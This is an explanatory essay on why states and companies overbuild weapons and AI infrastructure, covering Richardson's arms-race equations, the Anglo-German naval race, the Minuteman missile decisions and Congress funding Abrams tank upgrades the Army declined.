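# Why states and companies build more weapons and AI than security requires

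## Security reasons and domestic reasons for building weapons

An arms race is a competition in which rival states increase their weapons partly in response to each other. Scholars usually explain such races in one of two ways. The action-reaction explanation is that a state arms because its rival arms. The domestic explanation is that a state arms because groups inside it gain from arming: companies that sell weapons, officers who command them, workers who build them and politicians who represent those workers. Most build-ups probably have some of both causes. The mixture affects how a race can be slowed, because a state that arms for jobs rather than out of fear may continue even after its rival stops.

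A similar question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments are spending very large sums on chips and data centers, and a common justification is rivalry between firms or between the United States and China. The German broadcaster DW reported that in January 2025 President Joe Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex", deliberately echoing an older warning about weapons. Most of the methods for judging such claims come from the study of weapons.

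### The security dilemma

In the action-reaction explanation, states can build up weapons against each other even if none of them is aggressive. No government above them can enforce promises, so each state looks after its own safety, and the weapons it buys for safety can also threaten its neighbors. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of this problem. Unlike a householder who puts bars on the windows, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping cannot avoid threatening others, in this case every state with a coast, a colony or a merchant fleet.

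Jervis used the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, to explain the logic. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and all eat well, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. Similarly, each state would most like everyone to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed while others are not, its third is for everyone to be armed, and its last is to be the only one without weapons. The states may fail to disarm even though they all prefer it, because a state that disarms while others stay armed gets its worst outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harsher version in which each state would most like to be the only one armed. If two states play it only once, each does better by arming whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed.

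A state does not always need to match what its rival builds. Jervis argued that a state which could survive being cheated or attacked by surprise has time to wait and see, because it can mobilize late and still be safe. A small country surrounded by strong neighbors does not have that time. How urgently a state needs to respond to a rival's build-up therefore depends on its situation, though leaders may feel more vulnerable than they are.

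Jervis thought that even states content with the existing order would find it especially hard to cooperate when pressure from the arms industry and the armed services led a state to value arms for their own sake. The security dilemma eases when other domestic needs compete for the money.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who began writing down equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes how his two equations came to organize most later study of arms races:

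dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here t is time, and x and y are the levels of arms of two states, A and B, measured for example in warships or military spending. Those levels change at the rates dx/dt and dy/dt. The number k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l how strongly B reacts to A's. The more arms a state has, the more the expense holds back further growth. Richardson called this effect fatigue, and a and b represent it. The constants g and h represent grievance, a push to arm that would exist even if the rival had no weapons.

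The race comes to rest where neither level is changing. Setting both rates to zero and solving gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

If ab is larger than kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and the two states settle at these levels. If ab is smaller than kl and both grievances are positive, each reaction provokes a larger one and arms grow without limit. Richardson suggested that such growth could end in war, and Smith adds that in principle it could also end in bankruptcy.

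If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, then ab − kl is 0.75, the numerator of each fraction is 15, and both states settle at 15/0.75 = 20. At that level, state A's reaction of 10 and grievance of 10 balance its fatigue of 20.

Suppose domestic pressure in state A, say from shipbuilders who want orders, raises its g by 6, to 16, and nothing else changes. A's arms, previously steady at 20, start to grow at a rate of 6. If B did not respond, A would stop at 26. But B reacts to A's growth, A reacts to B's reaction, and the process ends with A at 28 and B at 24. The domestic pressure of 6 therefore adds 12 units of arms in total, 4 of them in B, which had no such pressure.

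State B's equation contains x but not g, so its planners see A rise from 20 to 28 but cannot tell from that number that a shipyard was the cause. To them, it is a larger threat. Officials in A can now point to B's rise from 20 to 24 as proof that A's new weapons were necessary, even though A caused that rise.

The same outcome can arise without any domestic pressure. If g returns to 10 and k rises from 0.5 to 0.75, meaning that A has become more fearful of B, the two states again settle at 28 and 24.

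| Case | k | g | A settles at | B settles at | A's level if B disarmed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Domestic pressure in A | 0.5 | 16 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Greater fear in A | 0.75 | 10 | 28 | 24 | 10 |

An observer who knows only the final levels cannot tell which of the last two rows of the table applies. Smith calls this an identification problem and states it more generally: steady exponential growth in two countries' arms may come from mutual reaction, from a military-industrial complex inside each, or from both responding to a third country. Statistical tests have found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. The last column shows how the two cases differ if the rival disarms. The fearful state goes back to 10, but the state under domestic pressure falls only to 16.

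The equations have well-known limits. Their symbols can be interpreted in more than one way. As Smith points out, *a* could equally stand for the speed at which a state approaches a target, or for bureaucratic inertia, and domestic pressure is also just one possible interpretation of *g*. The model also leaves out deliberate decisions by states, and Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

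Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, put the thinking back in. In the simplest version of his model two equal states choose, period after period, whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the build-up is worth its cost, both states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still, and then both stop. That stopping point is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(m − 1). When an attacker needs three times the defender's force, one unit each is enough. When it needs only one and a half times, the figure is three, and at 1.1 times it is eleven. (If the build-up would cost too much, the states fight at the outset instead.)

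This defines "enough" exactly in theory, though in practice nobody knows m. Beyond the stopping point, another weapon costs money and adds no safety.

### Who gains from arming

Some scholars think the action-reaction explanation is mostly wrong. Smith quotes the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who held that the histories of individual weapons make it "at least highly dubious" and that each state's own armaments policy is the real driver. If he is right, someone inside the state must want weapons that security does not require and be able to get them.

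Economists explain how a government can end up buying weapons it doesn't need by pointing to concentrated benefits and spread costs. When a policy benefits a few people a lot and costs everyone else a little, only the few organize around it. If, for example, a government with 150 million taxpayers spends $1.5 billion on an aircraft it could do without, each taxpayer loses $10. Hardly anyone will study the defense budget to save $10. The manufacturer stands to gain or lose the whole contract, so it can sensibly spend millions on lobbying, and its workers have good reason to vote with the contract in mind.

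*The Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, applies this reasoning to American defense contractors. Contractors use political influence to obtain income they could not earn in an open market, which economists call rent-seeking. Politicians can extract something in return. Officers and officials move through a "revolving door" between government jobs and jobs at the firms they buy from. Oversight is weak because legislators and voters know much less about a weapon than the people who build and operate it.

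The account is persuasive about why lobbying happens but less helpful for identifying which weapons are unnecessary. Even a tank that an army badly needs has a manufacturer, a workforce and a local representative. Because good and bad contracts both concentrate benefits on a few groups, vigorous lobbying is a reason to examine a program more closely, but not evidence of excess by itself.

President Eisenhower, a former general, made the phrase "military-industrial complex" famous. It refers to the armed services, arms companies and legislators who share an interest in military spending. In *Farewell to the Nation, January 17, 1961*, Eisenhower (1961) told Americans that three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and that the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations. He said the combination of an immense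 military and a large permanent arms industry was new in the American experience, and warned against its gaining "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

People who quote the warning often leave out the sentence in which Eisenhower accepted the "imperative need" for this establishment. He was not calling for its abolition. The word "unsought" allows for influence without any plot, since a town that depends on a missile factory will defend the missile whether or not the company asks it to. Earlier in the speech, Eisenhower had asked his listeners to weigh the cost of every proposal, military or civilian, against its hoped-for advantage, but he offered no method for doing so.

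### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Germany set out to build a battle fleet that Britain would have to take seriously. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, planned the fleet and wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Navy laws in 1898 and 1900 established the program. After Britain introduced the much more powerful Dreadnought type, Germany adopted a fixed rate of three large ships a year in 1906, and in 1908 it raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

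British leaders saw Germany's naval buildup as a mortal danger. Jervis quotes the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". The Germans, however, knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy. In the "navy scare" of 1909, the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up ship construction and responded with a huge building program and new taxes to help pay for it.

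By then both countries had large industries that depended on naval orders. Cutting back would hurt shipyards and, politicians feared, the national economy. Navy leagues promoted the fleets, newspapers covered ship launches eagerly, and political parties treated a first-rate navy as the mark of a strong nation. Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it began. When the war started in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

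Historians still disagree about why Germany started building its fleet. Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that financial and political interests at home had produced it, not foreign pressure. Walther Hubatsch later accepted Tirpitz's claim that the fleet was defensive. Weir (1982), in *The Origins of German Seapower*, describes both positions and adds evidence from the navy's files that weakens the crudest domestic explanation, that industry dictated the fleet. Industry profited, but the naval office usually got its way with the shipyards and won concessions on price and quality even from the Krupp-Dillinger monopoly in armor plate. This evidence does not refute Kehr, whose argument also covered parties and interest groups.

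Historians also disagree about the British side. Bönker reports that many historians of the Royal Navy now play down Germany's part in British decisions, and that British planners were more concerned with France and Russia until well after 1906.

Neither explanation accounts well for ambition abroad. According to Military Strategy Magazine, leaders before 1914 treated arms build-ups as opportunities and tools of policy, as well as threats. Tirpitz's fleet, for example, was meant to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power, an aim that reflected ambition more than fear. On the evidence here, ambition abroad probably started the German program, Britain's reaction made it a race, and interests at home made it hard to stop.

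### Rational and suboptimal arming

If motives are this hard to separate, it may be better to ask, as Glaser (2004) does in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, whether a build-up was the best available way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. Arming is rational when the international environment requires more weapons, and it remains the best policy even if it provokes a war, because the alternatives were worse. Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal if it is poorly matched to the environment. It leaves the state less safe than it could have been, and only races of this kind make war "unnecessarily likely".

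Both foreign and domestic causes can lead to either optimal or suboptimal arming. Domestic pressure is an obvious source of suboptimal arming, but leaders with no domestic economic motive can also misread a rival and arm suboptimally. A legislature that buys a submarine to save jobs may happen to buy one the navy needed.

Glaser applied the standard to several twentieth-century build-ups, including the German navy before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. He found that nearly all the states had armed suboptimally. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, called the result surprising. He thought the argument was coherent but doubted how far historical cases could guide present policy, and he noted that a theory built on evenly matched great powers is of little use to small and medium-sized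 states. When almost every state fails a standard, hindsight may also explain some of the failures, since leaders such as Tirpitz in 1898 did not know how hard Britain would respond.

### Three tests of excess

Overbuilding means building more than the stated purpose requires. Nobody can observe that requirement directly, so claims of overbuilding have to rely on indirect signs, of which three are useful, though all can mislead.

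One sign that a weapon was built for domestic reasons is that the military objected to it. Officers usually want more equipment, so it deserves weight when they tell a legislature to stop buying something. But the services also compete for money. An army that turns down tanks may want helicopters instead, and its objection then shows only that it ranks tanks lower, not that the country has too many. In Germany, many of the navy's critics wanted the money for land forces. A lack of objection from officers shows even less, since they may be among those who gain from the purchase.

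The last column of the table above gives another sign of domestic reasons, which is a build-up that ignores what the rival does. If a state keeps building at the same pace after its rival slows down, fear of that rival cannot be the whole reason. But large weapons take years to design and build, so planners have to work from forecasts, and a steady pace may be a sensible hedge or a way to keep skilled workers who would be hard to replace. The observer may also be watching the wrong rival, a mistake anyone would have made by comparing British shipbuilding in 1905 with Germany's alone. A state that does respond to its rival may still have domestic reasons. In the worked example, State A tracks B's building, but part of that building is a response to weapons that A's own lobbyists pushed for.

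The third test is whether a smaller force would have served the stated purpose. It comes closest to what Glaser had in mind, but it is the hardest to apply. Officials choose the purpose, and they can state it vaguely or expand it to justify the force they already want. If the purpose is "deterrence", they have to estimate how much damage would deter an enemy whose thinking is largely hidden. Having too few weapons may lose a war, which is worse than wasting money on too many, so a prudent government will want a margin of safety. No formula determines how large a margin is reasonable.

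A company ordinarily decides whether it needs to build something based on expected profit, not national security. A data center is worth building if the income expected over its life covers its cost, including the return investors could have earned elsewhere. A data center that costs $10 billion and becomes obsolete in five years must bring in about $2.6 billion a year after running costs if investors require a 10 percent annual return. A company that builds it while expecting only half that income is overbuilding, even if the machines are useful.

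Rivalry complicates profit as a measure of overbuilding, much as it complicates security. A company may accept a loss on new capacity because it would lose existing business if it fell behind. When every company pays to compete but only one or a few can win, each company's spending can make sense even if the total exceeds what the industry could earn back. Profit also doesn't measure the effects on people who are neither owners nor customers. A data center that loses money may give researchers cheap computing, and a profitable one may raise its neighbors' electricity bills. Whether there is too much building depends on whether the standard is security, profit or the benefit to society, and a government that subsidizes the building may have all three in mind.

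## American and Soviet arms budgets in the Cold War

For about four decades the United States and the Soviet Union each planned its forces mainly against the other. *From the Archive* (2021), a reprinted Cold War essay, accepts that each government followed the other's arms programs almost desperately but doubts that this made the rivalry an arms race. A government can study its rival closely and then buy what it would have bought anyway. Declassified American records allow a detailed check of this for one weapon, the Minuteman missile.

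### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two Sputnik satellites that autumn. The "missile gap" was the claim that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The CIA (1975) traces the controversy over this claim to the intelligence estimate that followed the launches. John F. Kennedy used the claim against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 presidential campaign.

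In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, an official who reviewed the episode in 1968, listed most of the forecasts below.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, depending on the agency |
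| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place, and 75 to 125 by mid-1963 |

In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the known test range. Stoertz explained that analysts did not take the lack of firm evidence to mean there were no missiles, because they could not monitor most of the Soviet Union.

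Air Force intelligence backed the forecast of 700 launchers, the director of central intelligence backed 400, and the Army and Navy backed 200. The services' positions suited their budgets, since the Air Force operated the American ICBMs and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But even the Army and Navy's figure was well above what the agencies expected a year later, so self-interest cannot explain the whole error.

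Photographs from the Corona spy satellites did much to settle how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), an intelligence estimate, concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, their propaganda had encouraged the belief that they had many. The US Air Force still dissented, putting the Soviet total at about 50. By then the United States had about 40 ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines.

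### How the United States settled on 1,000 Minutemen

Minuteman was a solid-fuel ICBM, simpler and cheaper than its predecessors, and most of the planned missiles would go in underground silos. The Air Force promoted it with advertisements, magazine stories and publicity tours, according to PopMatters' *The Missile Next Door*. In March 1961, before the sharp downward revision, Kennedy added 150 Minuteman missiles to the program. An officer explained at the *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961) that these partly replaced other missiles, because Kennedy had also dropped two squadrons of the larger Titan and deferred a mobile version of Minuteman.

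That September, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended having 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, 100 of them mobile. The Air Force wanted 2,600. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* also recorded what each service chief wanted to buy in the 1963 budget.

| Missiles to buy | Air Force | Navy and Marines | Army | McNamara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in silos | 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
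| Polaris, launched from submarines | 0 | 160 | 96 | 96 |
| Skybolt, launched from bombers | 92 | 0 | 0 | 92 |

All the chiefs faced the same Soviet Union, so the threat alone cannot explain these differences. An officer who has spent a career with bombers may sincerely believe in them, but that does not change the effect on the budget.

McNamara calculated that the larger force the services wanted would add about $10 billion to a five-year cost of $31 billion and bring very little benefit. The extra missiles were close to useless for threatening cities, because in 1967 either force could absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy 79 percent of the floor space of Soviet urban industry under middling assumptions, or 68 percent under pessimistic ones. They had some value against military targets. If everything went badly, the larger force would destroy 97 percent of the unprotected Soviet ICBM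 sites instead of 43 percent, and 78 percent of support airfields instead of 7 percent.

Kennedy's own advisers criticized the plan as too large. According to the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), most of those who reviewed the plan thought its forces exceeded what could be justified "on purely military grounds". They noted that McNamara's analysis also suggested a smaller force would be enough. They expected trouble with the public, which had come to believe that security required more and more missiles. Kennedy had doubts too. In a taped *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962), he reasoned that the weapons were good only for deterrence, then said, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building."

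In October 1963, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, compared three years of plans for American ballistic missiles and noticed that the justification kept changing while the planned total hardly moved. In 1961 the stated purpose was to strike Soviet forces in a controlled way. In 1962 it was to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 it was "assured destruction", the ability to devastate Soviet society even after a surprise attack. Over those years the planned total went from 1,987 missiles to 1,972, while the estimated number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. In his note, which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published, Kaysen suggested that the totals might be the minimum "the Services will accept".

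In December 1963, when the goal was 1,200 Minuteman missiles, budget director Kermit Gordon set out the case for slowing down in a *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963). Assured destruction meant killing 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Under expected conditions, American forces could do that in 1969 without any Minutemen. Under pessimistic assumptions, 950 Minutemen would kill 29 percent of the population and destroy 50 percent of industry, and 1,200 would raise those figures to 32 and 53 percent.

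The case for the last 250 missiles depended on the pessimistic assumptions. Kaysen counted six and supposed, generously, that each was as likely as not. If they were independent, the probability that all six would come true was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. They probably weren't independent, since a Soviet government that built more missiles than expected might well build more shelters and missile defenses. The true probability could therefore have been higher than 1 in 64, but Kaysen's point that planners had combined several worst cases still holds.

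Domestic politics also affected the decision. Gordon's list of arguments against a cut included the difficulty of getting Congress and the public to accept a budget with no further strategic build-up. Kaysen dropped the matter partly to avoid giving a target to "Goldwaterism", the hawkish politics of Senator Barry Goldwater. Industry also came up, but over a different weapon. Spurgeon Keeny, another White House aide, reported in a *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* that the president's science adviser would buy two or three attack submarines, instead of six, if necessary "to keep the yards busy".

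In late 1964 McNamara proposed cutting 200 Minuteman missiles from the program. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had no objection in principle, but he asked for proof that the cut would not leave Western Europe less protected (*Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). The force stayed at 1,000 missiles. That count understates the later buildup, because McNamara went on to plan for several independently aimed warheads on each of 400 of the missiles (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*).

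Fear of the Soviet Union probably explains why the United States wanted a large missile force quickly, and better intelligence helps explain why it did not buy 2,600 Minuteman missiles. Neither explains well why it bought 1,000 when the president's staff thought fewer would be enough. The best evidence suggests that the number was a compromise with the armed services and Congress, but that evidence comes from officials who were guessing at Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's reasons.

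### Testing whether budgets follow each other

Minuteman is only one weapon, and researchers have also tried to answer the question for whole budgets. Saris and Middendorp (1980), in *Arms Races*, observed that Richardson's equations and the models based on them all assume action and reaction between two nations. A common way to test this is regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. A simple version is

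U(t) = c + p·U(t−1) + r·S(t−1) + e(t)

Here U(t) is the American budget in year t, S(t−1) is the Soviet budget a year earlier, c is a constant, and e(t) is the part of the American budget the equation doesn't predict. The weight p measures how strongly the American budget follows its own level from the year before, and r measures how strongly it follows the Soviet one. If r is close to zero, knowing the Soviet budget doesn't improve a forecast based on last year's American budget.

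Majeski and Jones (1981) applied a more elaborate test of this kind to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly described as racing, and found that the two sides' spending was independent in most of them. *Defense budget interactions revisited*, a 1977 RAND study, looked at the United States, the Soviet Union and China together. It re-estimated an existing model with new CIA figures for Soviet spending, using two statistical techniques, and neither gave results good enough to guide American strategy.

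It is tempting to conclude that budgets have domestic causes, but a small r does not show that. Suppose the United States wants to match Soviet spending exactly, but closes only a tenth of the difference each year because most of its budget pays for troops, bases and weapons already on order. Then

U(t) = U(t−1) + 0.1·[S(t−1) − U(t−1)] = 0.9·U(t−1) + 0.1·S(t−1)

The regression would give a weight (p) of 0.9 to the previous year's American budget and a weight (r) of only 0.1 to the Soviet budget. Yet if both budgets start at 100 and the Soviet one jumps to 120 and stays there, the American budget reaches 102 after one year, about 108 after five, and eventually 120. The long-run reaction is r/(1 − p) = 0.1/0.1 = 1, which means the American budget eventually rises by as much as the Soviet one. A high p could reflect this slow but complete matching, or it could equally mean that contractors and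 legislators protect last year's programs, and the regression alone can't show which.

Trends cause the opposite mistake. If one budget grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 4 percent, for separate reasons, the two will be almost perfectly correlated over twenty years. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss how to handle such series. They also discuss the problem of expectations. A government that correctly foresees its rival's build-up may spend first, so the reaction seems to come before its cause. Dunne and Smith (2007) review similar difficulties in a later survey, *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*.

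Errors in the Soviet figures matter even more, because American officials could react only to what they believed at the time. In 1961 they were planning against forecasts of hundreds of Soviet launchers, when the Soviet Union had a couple of dozen at most. A researcher who used the true number might blame domestic pressure for an American buildup that was partly the result of an intelligence failure. The CIA also misjudged Soviet defense spending. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate in rubles, mainly because it had overrated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories, not because it had found twice as many weapons.

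Green points out in *Economics of the Arms Race* that budgets also don't fully reflect improvements in quality. A missile with three warheads may cost little more than one with a single warhead. For all these reasons, the regressions are weak evidence for either explanation, and the records of particular weapons probably deserve more weight.

### Soviet ministries and design bureaus

Some Soviet organizations gained from producing weapons, even though the country had no private arms companies or contested elections. By the 1970s nine ministries ran most of the defense industry, and a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated them. Dmitri Ustinov, who took charge of armaments production in 1941, became defense minister in 1976.

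Soviet engineers worked in design bureaus, each under a chief designer. A bureau whose missile went into production won money, staff, scarce materials and prestige, and its designer could start on the next missile. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had reason to prefer long production runs. The costs fell on Soviet consumers, who had no practical way to object. When a few groups benefit from weapons production and the costs are spread across the population, a state can therefore be pushed to overbuild even if nobody earns a profit.

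In the late 1960s, the Soviet missile designers Vladimir Chelomey and Mikhail Yangel and their patrons fought over which of the two would build the next generation of ICBMs. The leadership eventually approved both designs, and the Soviet Union deployed two new missiles with similar roles in the mid-1970s. The armed services lobbied too. The American estimate of September 1961 cited secret sources who reported that Soviet field forces were pressing for medium-range missiles of their own.

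Soviet leaders could also refuse requests for more weapons. They cut back long-range bombers in the 1950s and deployed few of their first ICBMs, which must have disappointed some who wanted more. They later had external reasons to build more, too. In 1961 McNamara was planning for a force with at least four times as many effective heavy bombers as the Soviet Union, together with hundreds of new missiles. A Soviet planner who saw those plans would have had reason to recommend a build-up even without pressure from lobbyists.

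### Did the Soviets build regardless?

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built weapons whether the United States built or cut back. Evidence from the 1960s offers some support for his claim. By December 1966, according to the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), the Soviet Union was deploying protected ICBMs faster than American intelligence had forecast the year before, although the United States had stopped adding Minutemen to its plans. But missiles take years to build, so the Soviet deployment could also have been a delayed response to the American build-up of 1961.

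The CIA's later estimates fit Brown's remark less well. In 1983 the agency reported that Soviet weapons procurement had hardly grown since 1976, and that total defense spending had been rising by about 2 percent a year, not the 4 or 5 percent it had estimated earlier. Procurement remained high, so Soviet forces were still receiving large numbers of new tanks, aircraft and missiles every year. Brown was right that the Soviets kept building, but they were not building faster, since procurement had leveled off three years before he spoke.

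The timing does not fit a simple action-reaction explanation either. Soviet procurement was still growing in the early 1970s, when American spending was falling as the Vietnam War wound down, and it stayed roughly flat when American spending rose from the end of the decade. Domestic causes can limit arming as well as increase it, and they probably explain why Soviet procurement leveled off. Economic growth was slowing, and Soviet factories struggled to produce more complicated weapons.

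### Deadlock

If Brown had been completely right, arms control would have been nearly hopeless. Political scientists call such a situation deadlock. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers to arm whatever the other does, but in deadlock both sides would also rather see everyone armed than everyone disarmed.

Domestic gains can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into the other game. The table shows a leader's payoffs before and after adding 2 points whenever the leader arms, to represent the jobs and political support that arming brings.

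| Outcome | Security alone | Security plus domestic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's own state arms | 4 | 6 |
| Neither state arms | 3 | 3 |
| Both states arm | 2 | 4 |
| Only the rival arms | 1 | 1 |

On security alone, both leaders would accept a treaty they could trust, because it would raise each payoff from 2 to 3. With the domestic gain included, the same treaty would lower each payoff from 4 to 3. Any leader whose domestic gain is larger than 1 would be worse off under the treaty, and one such leader is enough to block it. Inspections wouldn't help, because that leader would reject even a treaty that both sides were certain to keep.

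Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, studied how far unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation can slow arms races under different patterns of state preferences. They also considered how states misrepresent themselves and misread each other. These problems make deadlock hard to diagnose, because a state in a Prisoner's Dilemma also arms, and a state that wants no treaty may still negotiate for show. A serious, verifiable offer is better evidence of what a state wants than its arms budget.

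By that standard, the superpowers were not in deadlock over ballistic missile defenses, which they agreed to limit in a 1972 treaty. Kennedy's advisers had seen reasons for such a limit in 1961, when McNamara wanted to protect six cities with the Nike Zeus interceptor for $3.6 billion. They warned that other cities would demand the same protection, at a cost of about $15 billion, and that the Soviets could defeat the system with decoys. Both sides may prefer that neither has a weapon so expensive and easy to counter.

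Offensive missiles proved harder to reduce. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, credits the breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union, and much less to new technology, clever negotiating ideas or shifts in the balance of power. Obstacles that had seemed enormous under Brezhnev disappeared once the Soviet leadership's goals changed.

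## The tanks the US Army asked to stop buying

In the Minuteman dispute, the armed services wanted more missiles than the president's staff thought necessary. Fifty years later, the US Army asked to pause work on its main tank, the M1 Abrams, but Congress added money to keep the work going in every budget from fiscal year 2012 to 2015.

The Abrams entered service in 1980, and by 2011 the Army was no longer buying newly built ones. Workers at a plant in Lima, Ohio, rebuilt tanks from the 1980s as the latest version, with better computers, displays and radios, for about $7.5 million each. General Dynamics runs the government-owned plant, which is the only one in the country that makes tanks.

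### Four budgets

In 2011 the Army proposed suspending tank upgrades until 2017 and using the money to develop a new version. It expected to save $1.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's M-1 Abrams, M-2/M-3 Bradley, and M-1126 Stryker* (2016). Some House members asked for 70 upgraded tanks a year instead. GBH (2012) reported that Congress added $255 million for the 2012 fiscal year.

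The Army tried again in 2012. General Raymond Odierno, its chief of staff, told a House subcommittee on March 7 that "we don't need the tanks", because after recent overhauls the fleet was on average only two and a half years old. A week later, General Dynamics began asking lawmakers for just over $180 million to upgrade 33 more, according to Inside Defense's *House Lawmaker Brings In GAO To Referee Abrams Tank Plant Debate* (2012). The House then voted to add $181 million, and a Senate committee approved $91 million (DefenceTalk). The House figure seems to have come from the company, though this is an inference. The final bill, which President Obama signed in January 2013, contained $136 million (Associated Press' *Army will keep tanks rolling out of Ohio plant* (2013)), halfway between the two.

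HeraldNet's *Army says no to more tanks, but Congress insists* gives a widely repeated two-year total of $436 million. This is the sum of $255 million and the House's $181 million, so it probably doesn't use the $136 million in the final bill. That bill was an authorization act, which permits spending, but a separate appropriations act supplies the money, and the amounts can differ. *Congress Again Buys Abrams Tanks the Army Doesn't Want* puts the second year at $183 million.

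In April 2013 Army Secretary John McHugh called the tank upgrade "a great program, but at this time we don't need it". The next month 122 House members, about a third of them Democrats, wrote to him to object. Congress added money for 2014 and again for 2015.

| Fiscal year | Money Congress added for Abrams upgrades |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $255 million, for about 49 tanks |
| 2013 | $136 million in the authorization act, for 33 tanks; $181 million or $183 million in other reports |
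| 2014 | $90 million, though the Congressional Research Service also gives $346 million |
| 2015 | $120 million, in the authorization act of December 2014 |

The Army objected partly because it had other priorities. Lieutenant General Bob Lennox asked whether the Army should build more tanks "when you have enough" at the expense of communications networks and aircraft (*The Army's tank trap* (2012)). Odierno said the tanks were unnecessary.

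The National Guard's lobbying association disagreed. Five of the Guard's seven armored brigades still had an older model, and the association claimed that crews in the newer one could find targets 45 percent faster. The Army planned to start upgrading the older tanks in 2017, so the dispute was partly about when to upgrade. The extra tanks were of some use to the Army, even if it would have preferred to wait.

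### What a pause would have cost

Official estimates indicated that closing the plant and reopening it later would cost less than keeping it running, though the plant's supporters said the opposite.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Closing and reopening | Staying open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Army | $800 million | $2.1 billion |
| March 2012 | Army | $600 million to $800 million | $3 billion, at 70 tanks a year |
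| April 2013 | RAND, for the Army | $342 million | No figure reported |

McHugh announced the RAND figure and said it was well below the manufacturer's (*Army Secretary Favors 'Third-party' Approach to Engage Congress* (2013)). Congressional staff had reason to distrust the earlier numbers. One complained to Inside Defense that RAND's first study had only reviewed figures that the Army and General Dynamics supplied. Another said that nobody had reliably analyzed how little work the plant could survive on.

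The Army then hired the consulting firm A.T. Kearney to study the combat vehicle industry. Kearney found too much capacity for machining large structures and concluded that manufacturers had overstated what a break in production would cost the Army. BAE Systems, for instance, had said in 2012 that closing and restarting its line for the Bradley, an armored troop carrier, would cost $750 million. The Army estimated that shutting the line would cost about $50 million, according to slides described in Inside Defense's *Army Sends Congress Long-Awaited Analysis Of Combat Vehicle Industrial Base* (2014). Some of the gap has other causes. The lower figure leaves out restarting, and BAE had already closed several facilities and laid off workers, while the Army had brought forward other orders.

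Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check Kearney's work. GAO's *Army Combat Vehicles* (2015) judged the methods sound and the main findings well supported. A shutdown that costs the Army little can still ruin a small company, and GAO noted that Kearney had counted the consequences for the Army but not those for manufacturers or suppliers.

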